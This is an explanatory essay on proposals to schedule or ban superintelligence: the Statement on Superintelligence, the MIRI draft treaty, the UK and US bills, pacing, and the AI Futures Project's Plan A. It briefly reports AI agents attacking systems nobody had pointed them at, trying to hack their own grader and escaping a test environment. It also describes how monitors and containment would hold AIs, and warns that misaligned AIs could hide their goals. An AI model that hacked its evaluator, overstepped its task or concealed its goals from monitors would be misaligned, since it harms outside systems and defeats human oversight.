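# Should governments schedule the arrival of superintelligence or prevent it?

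## What does it mean to schedule superintelligence rather than prevent it?

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several large technology companies say they are trying to. Since 2025, researchers, campaigners and some of the companies' leaders have published rival proposals for what governments should do about it.

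Some of these proposals would schedule superintelligence, which means planning for it to be built eventually and trying to settle when, how fast or after which steps it arrives. Others would prevent it, which means trying to keep anyone from building it, with no presumption that somebody will later. The difference is easy to miss because governments would begin either plan in much the same way, by limiting how large an AI system a company may train and checking that nobody cheats.

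### The technology and its vocabulary

By late 2026 AI had overtaken people at many kinds of intellectual work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain". In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A trader quoted in Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* soon called Anthropic "the Riemann hypothesis cracking machine". People's ability to control AI has not kept up with its abilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that was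 grading them.

Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, describing it as before anything else "a superintelligence research company". In February 2026 Altman said that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to The News International's *AI superintelligence race*. Meta has a rival goal, "personal superintelligence", and planned to spend roughly $115 billion to $135 billion on AI in 2026. Microsoft's version is "humanist superintelligence", which the company describes as problem-oriented and tending towards the domain-specific, so it may not be superintelligence in the sense used here.

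The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered the US executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". As Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* pointed out, this stretches the term to cover today's AI. A treaty against "super intelligence" in that sense would outlaw chatbots. More careful definitions differ too. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A system could plausibly meet the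 Future of Life Institute's definition well before it met the draft treaty's, so two treaties with the same date or the same condition could forbid quite different machines.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so one chip alone would have needed nearly 130 years. Developers therefore run thousands of chips together in data centres that use a great deal of electricity.

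That gives governments some hope of verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Inspectors would have to find the chips and then establish what they are running. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would look for undeclared chips.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Scher and colleagues think this feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the loop was starting across the industry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control if nothing constrains the loop. This is the main technical obstacle to scheduling superintelligence, because a target date of 2040 would mean little if AI systems took over AI research in 2028.

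### The range of aims

Racing means building superintelligence as soon as possible and before one's rivals. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump said at the signing, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also wants the United States to outcompete China, but the essay covered in Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) argues that superintelligence should then be spread widely so that every person can direct it.

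Pacing means limiting how fast the most capable AI advances without stopping it. Amodei, its best-known advocate, says it leaves model training and technical progress running, and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The principles for legislation in the November essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through one by one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include a speed limit meant to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Altman and Elon Musk have both endorsed pacing, but they may not have meant the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would change what customers can buy but have little effect on when superintelligence arrives.

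Scheduling superintelligence by a fixed date means setting the year it arrives. The main example is Plan A, a July 2026 proposal for a verified US-China deal under which superintelligence arrives in 2040. In the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, it would arrive in 2030 without the deal. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the deal as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, which is meant to keep superintelligence from arriving before 2040.

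A conditional prohibition has no end date. It stays in force until stated conditions, called lifting conditions, are met. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has two: broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in (text in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A ban with periodic review commits the parties to meet and reconsider it at set intervals. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a review every three years but also suggests some lifting conditions, so the two categories can overlap.

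A permanent ban has no condition for lifting it and no review. It is often hard to tell whether campaigners for prohibition want a ban of this kind. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* argues that only a worldwide prohibition would address the threat of extinction, and that slowing down would not. This argument rules out pacing, but it doesn't obviously rule out building superintelligence in a century if somebody has removed the threat by then. The case in Persuasion rests on there being no technical solution in sight, a reason that would no longer apply if one were in sight.

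### Two tests

One way to distinguish scheduling from prevention is to ask whether the goal is for superintelligence to arrive eventually. Plan A counts as scheduling because, according to Axios' *First look*, it holds that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Amodei's pacing also counts, although it sets no dates, because the purpose of going slowly is to reach superintelligence safely. A permanent ban is clearly prevention.

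People can support the same conditional prohibition with different intentions. Hardin quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on what scientists must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence", and the actor Stephen Fry, who sees "simply no need" to reach for it. Both signed the same sentence, so we cannot use the signers' intentions to determine whether it schedules superintelligence or prevents it.

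It helps to ask what happens under an agreement if the date comes, or the parties disagree, and nobody acts. A prohibition with a fixed end date ends, while a conditional one continues until its condition is met. Readers can find the answer in the agreement's text without guessing at the drafters' motives. The test also identifies schedules that go by another name, such as a "pause" that lapses unless governments renew it.

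The tests sometimes give different answers, as they do for OpenAI's position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says it is imperative to continue building smarter AI, so arrival is the intended end. Yet it also proposes that developers should pass each new capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If OpenAI means this, it is proposing a schedule with the default outcome of a prohibition, because superintelligence would never arrive without the safeguards. But OpenAI concedes that reading the standards will "require some degree of judgment", and a halt is much weaker when the builders interpret it for themselves than when a rival government can insist on it.

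### Four clauses

Consider a made-up treaty between the United States and China that takes effect in January 2027. It caps the compute of any training run, puts large collections of chips under inspection and forbids companies to hand AI research over to AI. The two governments have agreed on all of this. One article remains open, the one about superintelligence itself, and the drafters have four wordings for when a party may build it:

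- "not before 2040"
- "not until it is shown safe"
- "not, with a review every ten years"
- "not"

All four treaties require the same conduct for thirteen years, until 2040, provided that nobody shows superintelligence to be safe before then and the 2037 review leaves the ban unchanged. During that time, a laboratory in California or Hangzhou would face the same cap, inspectors and penalties under any of the four.

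Suppose that any change to the treaty needs the consent of both governments, that a demonstration of safety counts only if both accept it, and that a ban under review stays in force unless the review lifts it. What a company may do on 1 January 2040 then depends on the treaty's wording and on what the two governments think.

| In January 2040 | "Not before 2040" | "Not until it is shown safe" | "Not, with a review every ten years" | "Not" |
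|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both think building it is safe | Legal | Legal once both accept the evidence | Illegal until the 2047 review or an earlier amendment | Illegal until they amend the treaty |
| They disagree | Legal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Both think it is unsafe | Legal unless they agree on an extension | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

The wording matters most when the governments disagree. Under "not before 2040", the government more willing to build gets its way by doing nothing, whereas under the other three wordings the warier government does. Even if both fear superintelligence, the date means they have to negotiate an extension before 2040, and either can demand concessions in return for signing.

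The three wordings without a date differ less than they seem to. Two governments that agree superintelligence is safe can amend even a bare "not", since states can always change a treaty by common consent. They can also withdraw from it, however it is worded. Unlike a bare "not", "not until it is shown safe" sets a standard, so a government that believes it has met that standard can accuse the other of bad faith for refusing to agree.

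The review clause is the riskiest. If the drafters had made the ban lapse unless each review renewed it, a deadlocked conference in 2037 would make superintelligence legal three years earlier than a ban worded "not before 2040" would.

### Why the wording matters before 2040

The choice between scheduling superintelligence and preventing it matters now, even if governments sign an agreement before settling it, because people act today on what they expect to be legal in 2040.

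Suppose a company thinks superintelligence would be worth $100 billion to it in 2040, and it discounts future earnings at 10 per cent a year. If it believes superintelligence will be allowed on that date, the prize is worth about $29 billion at the start of 2027. If it instead faces a conditional prohibition, and sees a 25 per cent chance that the parties will have lifted it by then, the prize is worth about $7 billion. If it believes the ban is permanent, the prize is worth nothing. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would give the same ranking, and a larger expected prize justifies more spending on chip designs, power supply and lobbying long before superintelligence is allowed. Companies that had spent thirteen years preparing would also fight an extension in 2039. But a deadline might draw money into safety research that an open-ended ban would not.

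Governments would form expectations too. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, told Axios that delay gives society more time to prepare. A known year makes it easier to plan that preparation, and also to plan for rivalry. If each government expects the other to start building on the first permitted day, each has a reason to be ready by then. Under a ban with no end date, the only reason to get ready is the suspicion that somebody will cheat or withdraw.

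A fair objection is that thirteen years is a very long time in politics, and an investor who expects the treaty to collapse by 2032 will treat the four wordings alike. That seems right, and it means that the wording matters more when people expect the treaty to last.

The wording also affects who joins. Anyone who shares Miotti's view that slowing down leaves the threat untouched has little reason to back a date. Amodei has little reason to back an unconditional ban, because he thinks stopping would forgo great benefits and risk letting authoritarian states build AI first. A condition can unite a wider group. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist who signed the Statement, told the Future of Life Institute that it is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But because the signatories hold a wider range of views, they may disagree later about whether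 anyone has met the condition.

### The Global South

Most of the states that a worldwide agreement would need use frontier AI, the most capable kind, but do not build it. Many are in the Global South, a common term for the countries of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia. The term follows history and income more than latitude, so it includes India, which lies north of the equator, but not Australia, which lies south of it.

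People disagree about whether China belongs to the Global South. Its government says that it does and describes China as a developing country. At the United Nations, China often acts alongside the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries there. Those who would exclude China point out that it has the world's second-largest economy and a permanent seat, with a veto, on the Security Council. India did not invite China to the Voice of Global South summit that it hosted in January 2023.

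For AI, the case for counting China separately is stronger than usual. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have built their own advanced models, as Khaleej Times noted. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, China and the United States would at first be the only members of the council that governs the agreement, and each would have a veto. Countries such as Kenya or Bolivia would initially have no frontier developers to restrain and no vote on when the restrictions end.

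## Which current proposals ask when, and which ask whether?

Campaigners and companies call their proposals "bans", "moratoria" or "pacing", but these labels are a poor guide to whether a proposal schedules superintelligence or prevents it. The wording that would determine what a company may do is a better guide, because it often shows whether the backers intend superintelligence to arrive eventually, and nearly always shows what happens if nobody acts.

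The best-known early text, an open letter from March 2023, raised both questions. Bengio, Russell and Musk were among the more than 1,000 people from industry and science who asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months". If the laboratories refused, governments were to impose a moratorium, as Senator Bernie Sanders's office recalled in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The signers also asked whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might replace it, according to the copy of the letter on Longterm Wiki. But the pause they requested was only about when, since it would expire unless extended. Bengio and Russell later signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which sets conditions instead of a duration.

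### Bans with a way out

The Statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. Both conditions are therefore necessary for lifting the ban, but not sufficient. If both were met in 2035, a government could keep the ban without contradicting the Statement. In the press release, Hardin more loosely describes a prohibition "until" the technology is reliably safe and has public support, which suggests that the ban would then end.

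Some signers have objections that no scientific consensus could resolve. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the US National Security Council, objects only while developers cannot be sure the technology will stay under human control. Moore could still support the ban after scientists had satisfied Wolfsthal, and the Statement gives neither of them a reason to change position.

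The Future of Life Institute released a US poll alongside the Statement. In it, 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That is support for a conditional ban, and it is little evidence of how many Americans would back a permanent one. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, apparently counting everyone except the 5 per cent who favoured the unregulated status quo. That 95 per cent would include people who wanted light regulation and rapid progress.

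The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looks stricter, but Scher and colleagues say they want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. Article I forbids the parties to develop superintelligence "by any means", and Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, but the title refers to "premature" creation. Scher and colleagues end by hoping that superintelligence, "when eventually developed", will benefit humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the agreement would allow time for, among other things, research into the safe design of superhuman minds.

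Judged by its aims, then, one of the strictest proposed treaties leans towards scheduling. The phrase "when eventually developed" could be a prediction rather than a wish, but people who wanted to avoid superintelligence for ever would have little use for research into designing it.

The treaty's default outcome is still a prohibition. In the report that accompanies the treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the ban, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and a globally monitored development project. The treaty's articles don't include these conditions. To lift the ban, the Executive Council would have to amend the treaty by consensus. At first the Council would consist of the United States and China, so the ban would stay if they disagreed. Every party may attend the review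 conference held every three years, but the conference cannot end the ban.

A state can withdraw on 12 months' notice, though it would gain less than it might from leaving an ordinary treaty. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort.

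Whether the ban would prevent superintelligence depends on its computing limits as well as its duration. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a secret run on a cluster that size would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

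On its own, this cap would only delay superintelligence, in effect scheduling it for an unknown date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could match what had taken 10²⁵ when the treaty began after about two years, and 10²⁶ after about four. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

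Deadlock is dangerous for the same reason. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body may tighten a threshold immediately, but after thirty days the change needs the Executive Council's approval, and either member can refuse. If researchers kept finding better methods in secret and the two governments could not agree on a lower cap, the ban would remain in force while its limits permitted more and more capable systems.

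Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a similar treaty to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Article I of the book's treaty matches the first article of the MIRI draft almost word for word, so the two are not independent proposals. Read alone, the article is a prohibition with no date or condition.

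The philosopher Nick Bostrom has questioned whether the two authors mean it that way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay and with help from genetically engineered supergeniuses. *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It confirms the unlimited duration. For their views on eventually building superintelligence, Bostrom relies on a separate text by the two, and the treaty contains no plan for building it later. The *Preamble* only hints at that possibility, when the parties affirm the need to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions".

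Even if Bostrom is right about what Yudkowsky and Soares want, there is no inconsistency. They can want a treaty of "unlimited duration" and still hope that somebody will one day have good reason to end it, because the phrase means only that the treaty has no expiry date. The notes to Article XV give two examples of such treaties that ended: the 1947 trade agreement that the World Trade Organization's rules replaced, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019.

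Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour member of the House of Lords and former minister, has made a vaguer request. On 29 January 2026, he asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026). In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published the following month, he urged governments to heed calls for a prohibition "for the foreseeable future". He also wanted safeguards so that development "only proceeds in a safe and controllable manner", which implies that it will proceed.

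Hunt does not say what would end the moratorium or what would happen if governments could not agree on ending it. His choice of precedents doesn't settle these questions either. One is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose parties renounced chemical weapons with no expiry date and no test of when they might make them again. If that is the model, "moratorium" is the wrong word, because it implies a temporary ban.

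### Bans without one

In a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder and head of the non-profit ControlAI, calls for an international prohibition on superintelligence. The essay includes no condition for lifting the ban. Miotti adds that even a technical solution would not be enough, because another company or country could still rush ahead without it. By that reasoning, an alignment breakthrough alone would not justify lifting the ban.

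Miotti thinks there is a deadline for starting the ban, because better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. This is why Miotti's September 2026 essay is titled *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

ControlAI has also written a bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in the UK Parliament on 8 September 2026. The draft would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Ministers would also have to seek a worldwide prohibition.

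The draft defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The crime depends on what a system could do, so evidence that it would never do it makes no difference. A defendant also may not plead that the work was meant to be beneficial or followed a voluntary safety code. A developer who met both conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence could still go to prison.

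As worded, the ban is permanent, with no expiry date, scheduled review or condition for lifting it. This is probably deliberate, since other provisions do have time limits. An emergency order to a developer, for example, lasts at most six months unless the Home Secretary renews it. The ban would still be easier to undo than MIRI's treaty, because a later Parliament could repeal it by an ordinary majority without American or Chinese agreement.

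In an essay for the radio station LBC, Miotti says that the campaign is not against AI in general, but the draft covers more than this suggests. It treats work designed to improve certain dangerous skills as helping to develop superintelligence, and one of those skills is breaking into computer systems without meaningful human direction. A company that trained a model to do this to help defenders find their own weaknesses might be committing a crime.

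The bill will probably not become law in this form. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government, and such bills very rarely pass, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

The most explicit proposal to prevent superintelligence comes from the United States. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would "permanently ban" it, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had established safety rules. Because only the pause has a condition for lifting it, "permanently" seems to be meant literally.

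They are less clear about what they would ban permanently. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than far outperforming the best humans at essentially everything, and some systems on sale in late 2026 arguably meet it already. The new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, which could include these systems.

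Sanders's own argument is about systems "that humanity cannot fully control". If researchers learned to control superintelligence, the ban would remain in place even though this argument no longer applied. The final wording may differ from the summary. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not yet released the full text and that it was unclear how much support the bill had.

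### Pacing

Supporters of a prohibition want restraint now and argue about what should end it. Most supporters of pacing argue about what should start it.

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The full text, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, contains no request to slow down now. If the government did everything the signers ask and nothing more, companies could still develop AI as fast as they liked.

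As with the Statement on Superintelligence, people with different aims signed the same text. One OpenAI employee, viemccoy, looks forward to a "pantheon of artificial superintelligences" and promises to fight any attempt at a permanent pause. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Both can support building the tools, because inspectors could use much the same methods to check compliance with a limit on the pace of development or with a halt.

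Soares objected to the phrase that introduces the letter's case for buying time, "To realize AI's potential", because he thinks it assumes that AI is a great good that needs a little extra care. Mowshowitz finds the criticism too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside". Soares seems right about the phrase, since it presents the extra time as a way to arrive at advanced AI in better shape. But the phrase doesn't change what the letter requests, and a government that wanted a permanent ban could also grant the request.

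Sam Altman's support for pacing also leaves the timing open. In July he told reporters that he had discussed the need to pace AI "as the models get more capable" and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's endorsement says pacing will be needed "at some point in the future". Miotti notes that Altman called for pacing again in September, but none of these statements commits him to a date for starting it or for the arrival of superintelligence.

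Amodei's September essay takes a more definite position on whether to build superintelligence. It rejects stopping altogether, so he disagrees with the prohibitionists about more than timing. In February, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office, Amodei had said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Both men were setting conditions for restraint to begin, so development would continue if no other country acted. Under a ban that has conditions for lifting it, development would stay stopped until those conditions were met.

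Limiting the pace of AI progress also requires a way to measure it. Training compute is a poor measure because, as Scher and colleagues explain, better methods extract more capability from the same number of operations. Anthropic's December 2026 paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, addresses how to measure capability itself. This work concerns the question of when, although anyone enforcing a prohibition would need similar measurements to tell how close a system was to the forbidden level.

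The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Because the Act would not set those limits itself, it would leave the choice between when and whether to whoever held office. It would not slow capabilities at all if officials never used the power or a later administration opposed using it, and it would halt capability growth if officials set the permitted rate at zero.

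President Trump rejected both pacing and prohibition in his September 2026 speech to the United Nations. His position belongs with racing, which by default lets superintelligence arrive whenever a company manages to build it.

### How few texts ask for "never"

The table applies both tests. "Unclear" means that the wording does not settle the matter or that its backers disagree.

| Proposal | Do its backers mean superintelligence to arrive? | What happens if nobody acts further? |
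|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Unclear | The ban continues |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Apparently, once it is safe | The ban continues |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Unclear; Bostrom thinks so | The ban continues |
| Hunt's moratorium | Apparently, once it is safe | Unclear |
| ControlAI's UK bill | No | The ban continues |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | No | The ban continues |
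| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Unclear | Development continues |
| Amodei's pacing | Yes | Development continues, within any limits already in force |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Unclear | Development continues until officials set a limit |
| Trump's position | Yes | Development continues |

The rows for the two bills assume that each has become law. These are the only proposed bans whose backers show no sign of wanting superintelligence later, and only Sanders and Casar use the word "permanently". Both are national bills that may not pass, and neither could stop a company abroad, although each would commit its government to seeking an international ban. No treaty in the table explicitly proposes a permanent ban.

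None of these proposals sets a year for superintelligence either. Plan A does, choosing 2040, while the alternative it calls Plan S would halt the development of AI capabilities. Most of the current argument is therefore between people who would allow superintelligence under some circumstances but disagree about what should happen in the meantime. MIRI and Amodei both describe a future in which somebody builds it safely. If governments deadlock, however, MIRI's treaty would keep it illegal, while Amodei's pacing would let companies keep moving towards it.

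Counting texts can understate how many people want superintelligence never to be built. Stephen Fry and Johnnie Moore both consider it unnecessary but signed a conditional statement. A coalition that includes Bengio could hardly have agreed on anything stronger. A demanding enough condition can also work like a permanent ban. If a broad scientific consensus on safety never forms, the Statement prohibits superintelligence forever, so a signer who expects that outcome doesn't need an explicit permanent ban.

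The count may also overstate how many proposals seek a permanent ban. Campaigners might leave out a lifting condition because a simple ban is easier to explain, or because they see no point in negotiating the end of a ban that does not yet exist. Miotti does not discuss lifting the ban, which could be for either of these reasons or because he wants it to be permanent.

People at the companies are also asking whether to build superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta, in a November 2026 post, urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence will be built and that the only open question is how to build it safely. But he began the post by announcing that superintelligence "is arriving", and although he called for the industry to depart from its "default path", he proposed no rule that would make it do so.

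## How would a planned delay until 2040 work?

The most detailed proposal for scheduling superintelligence is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, directed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out as a year-by-year story, *AI 2040*. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast in which companies race to superintelligence and people end up either extinct or ruled by a tiny group. Plan A is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and describes what its six authors think governments should do instead.

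Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the US government in the story makes only good decisions, while every other government behaves as the authors think it would in reality, which includes cheating when that is to its advantage. The authors chose to write a story because they think most AI policies look workable only until somebody describes in detail how they would succeed.

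The name "Plan A" comes from Greenblatt (2025), who ranked plans by the political will they would require in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Plan A required the most because it needed strong international cooperation, and it allowed about ten years for safety work. In the 2026 scenario, Plan D is a race at full speed, and Plan C is a slowdown of a few months, short enough to keep the American lead. Plan B adds measures to hold China back, possibly including sabotage. Plan S, for "shut it all down", is a halt.

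### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US presidential election, and the winner offers China a deal. The two governments agree in 2029, about a year before companies would have fully automated AI research. Each country declares its chips, and everyone stops training new models for roughly a year while negotiators settle the rules for resuming. Companies can keep selling their existing models.

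Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise together. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still build and sell the models, but in monitored data centres. By about 2035 AI matches the best human professionals in practically every field while being much faster and cheaper. The governments hold it at that level, which the plan calls "top-expert-dominating AI".

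They stop there because the authors think people could still contain AI of that kind even if it had the wrong goals. The AIs would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Other AIs, from rival companies and countries, would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Astral Codex Ten concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence. The pause is meant to let billions of these AIs work on alignment before anybody builds a system that guards could not contain.

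In the story, they succeed by about 2040. Governments then give AIs they trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make everyday policy. Those AIs build superintelligence.

Plan A would delay superintelligence but hardly delay AI. In Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of their interview with Kokotajlo, the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, before governments cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend" paid out of AI's profits. Plan A would therefore do very little for someone who wants to restrain AI mainly to protect employment.

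Kokotajlo gives the plan four principles. The first is to buy time, by banning intelligence explosions and letting AI improve at a steadier pace. The second is research transparency. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, though customers' conversations would stay private. They would not publish the finished models, because anyone with a copy could remove its safeguards.

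The third principle is to spread AI widely, so that no company or country has a monopoly. Kokotajlo thinks this would follow from the first two, since laggards can catch up with leaders who move slowly and publish everything. The fourth is that the deal should be reversible. If it breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres built under it and return to roughly their starting positions.

The second and fourth principles conflict because nobody can make the world forget a published algorithm. The plan is therefore for most improvement to come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, since governments can destroy the chips used for those runs.

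To verify the deal, inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records and track new ones from the few factories that can make them to monitored sites. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project running on the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Much of the inspection equipment does not exist yet. Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the group's own assessment lists core parts of the work as behind schedule or not started, while the story allows about three years to go from prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

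### The authors' odds

Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. In August 2026, Kokotajlo discussed with Lawfare how his own estimate had risen from 15 to 18 per cent after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside systems the month before. He sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

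Kokotajlo's numbers imply about a 15 per cent chance that governments adopt Plan A and avoid catastrophe (0.18 × 0.85). These low odds aren't a strong argument against recommending the plan, because a plan that governments will probably reject can still be better than every alternative. The odds do matter to anyone deciding how to divide effort between Plan A and work that would help if it fails.

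Kokotajlo worries more about the start date than the end date. His median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before the two governments in the story have agreed to anything. The story's 2030 date for superintelligence without a deal fits the views of his co-author Thomas Larsen, who led the project, better than his own. In Kokotajlo's view, a government that followed the story's calendar exactly would more likely than not act too late.

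### Is 2040 a date or an estimate?

The 2040 date is mostly an estimate. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved by then. Alexander writes that the AIs start an intelligence explosion soon after the 2040 handover only "for narrative flow", and that if they said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time. Eli Lifland, Alexander's co-author, says the rule is to proceed to superintelligence once there is very high confidence in alignment, which in the story happens to take five years from the start of the hold.

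Under Plan A, the two governments raise the ceiling together, so it stays where it is if they disagree. Despite the plan's title, no ban simply ends on 1 January 2040. In the made-up treaty between the United States and China, this would be closer to "not until it is shown safe" than to "not before 2040". The goal is still for superintelligence to arrive, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that "we do wanna build superintelligence eventually".

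The choice of title has consequences, though. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Richard Ngo, a researcher who commented on drafts, advised the group to remove all the dates so that readers would focus on the details. Mowshowitz disagrees because he thinks a story needs dates and that critics would have mocked one without them. Both may be right, since a story does need dates, but a company or defence ministry that remembers only "2040" will plan around that year.

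The estimate also reflects a rough deadline. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives three reasons not to wait too long: treaties decay, secret projects make progress, and better chips and algorithms could make monitoring impossible, a risk Miotti also warns about. He concludes that the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. Permission to extend the hold indefinitely is worth much less if the deal is unlikely to last.

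Even Kokotajlo doubts that ten years is enough. He thinks a decade probably would not be enough if only people did the research. His hope depends on reaching AIs that are about as good as human researchers and are honestly helping, after which a few years might be enough. But AIs with the wrong goals could hide them until it was too late to correct them, so researchers cannot simply test the AIs, find the fault and fix it. Asked for his overall view, Kokotajlo said that people will not solve these problems in time.

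### The case for a halt

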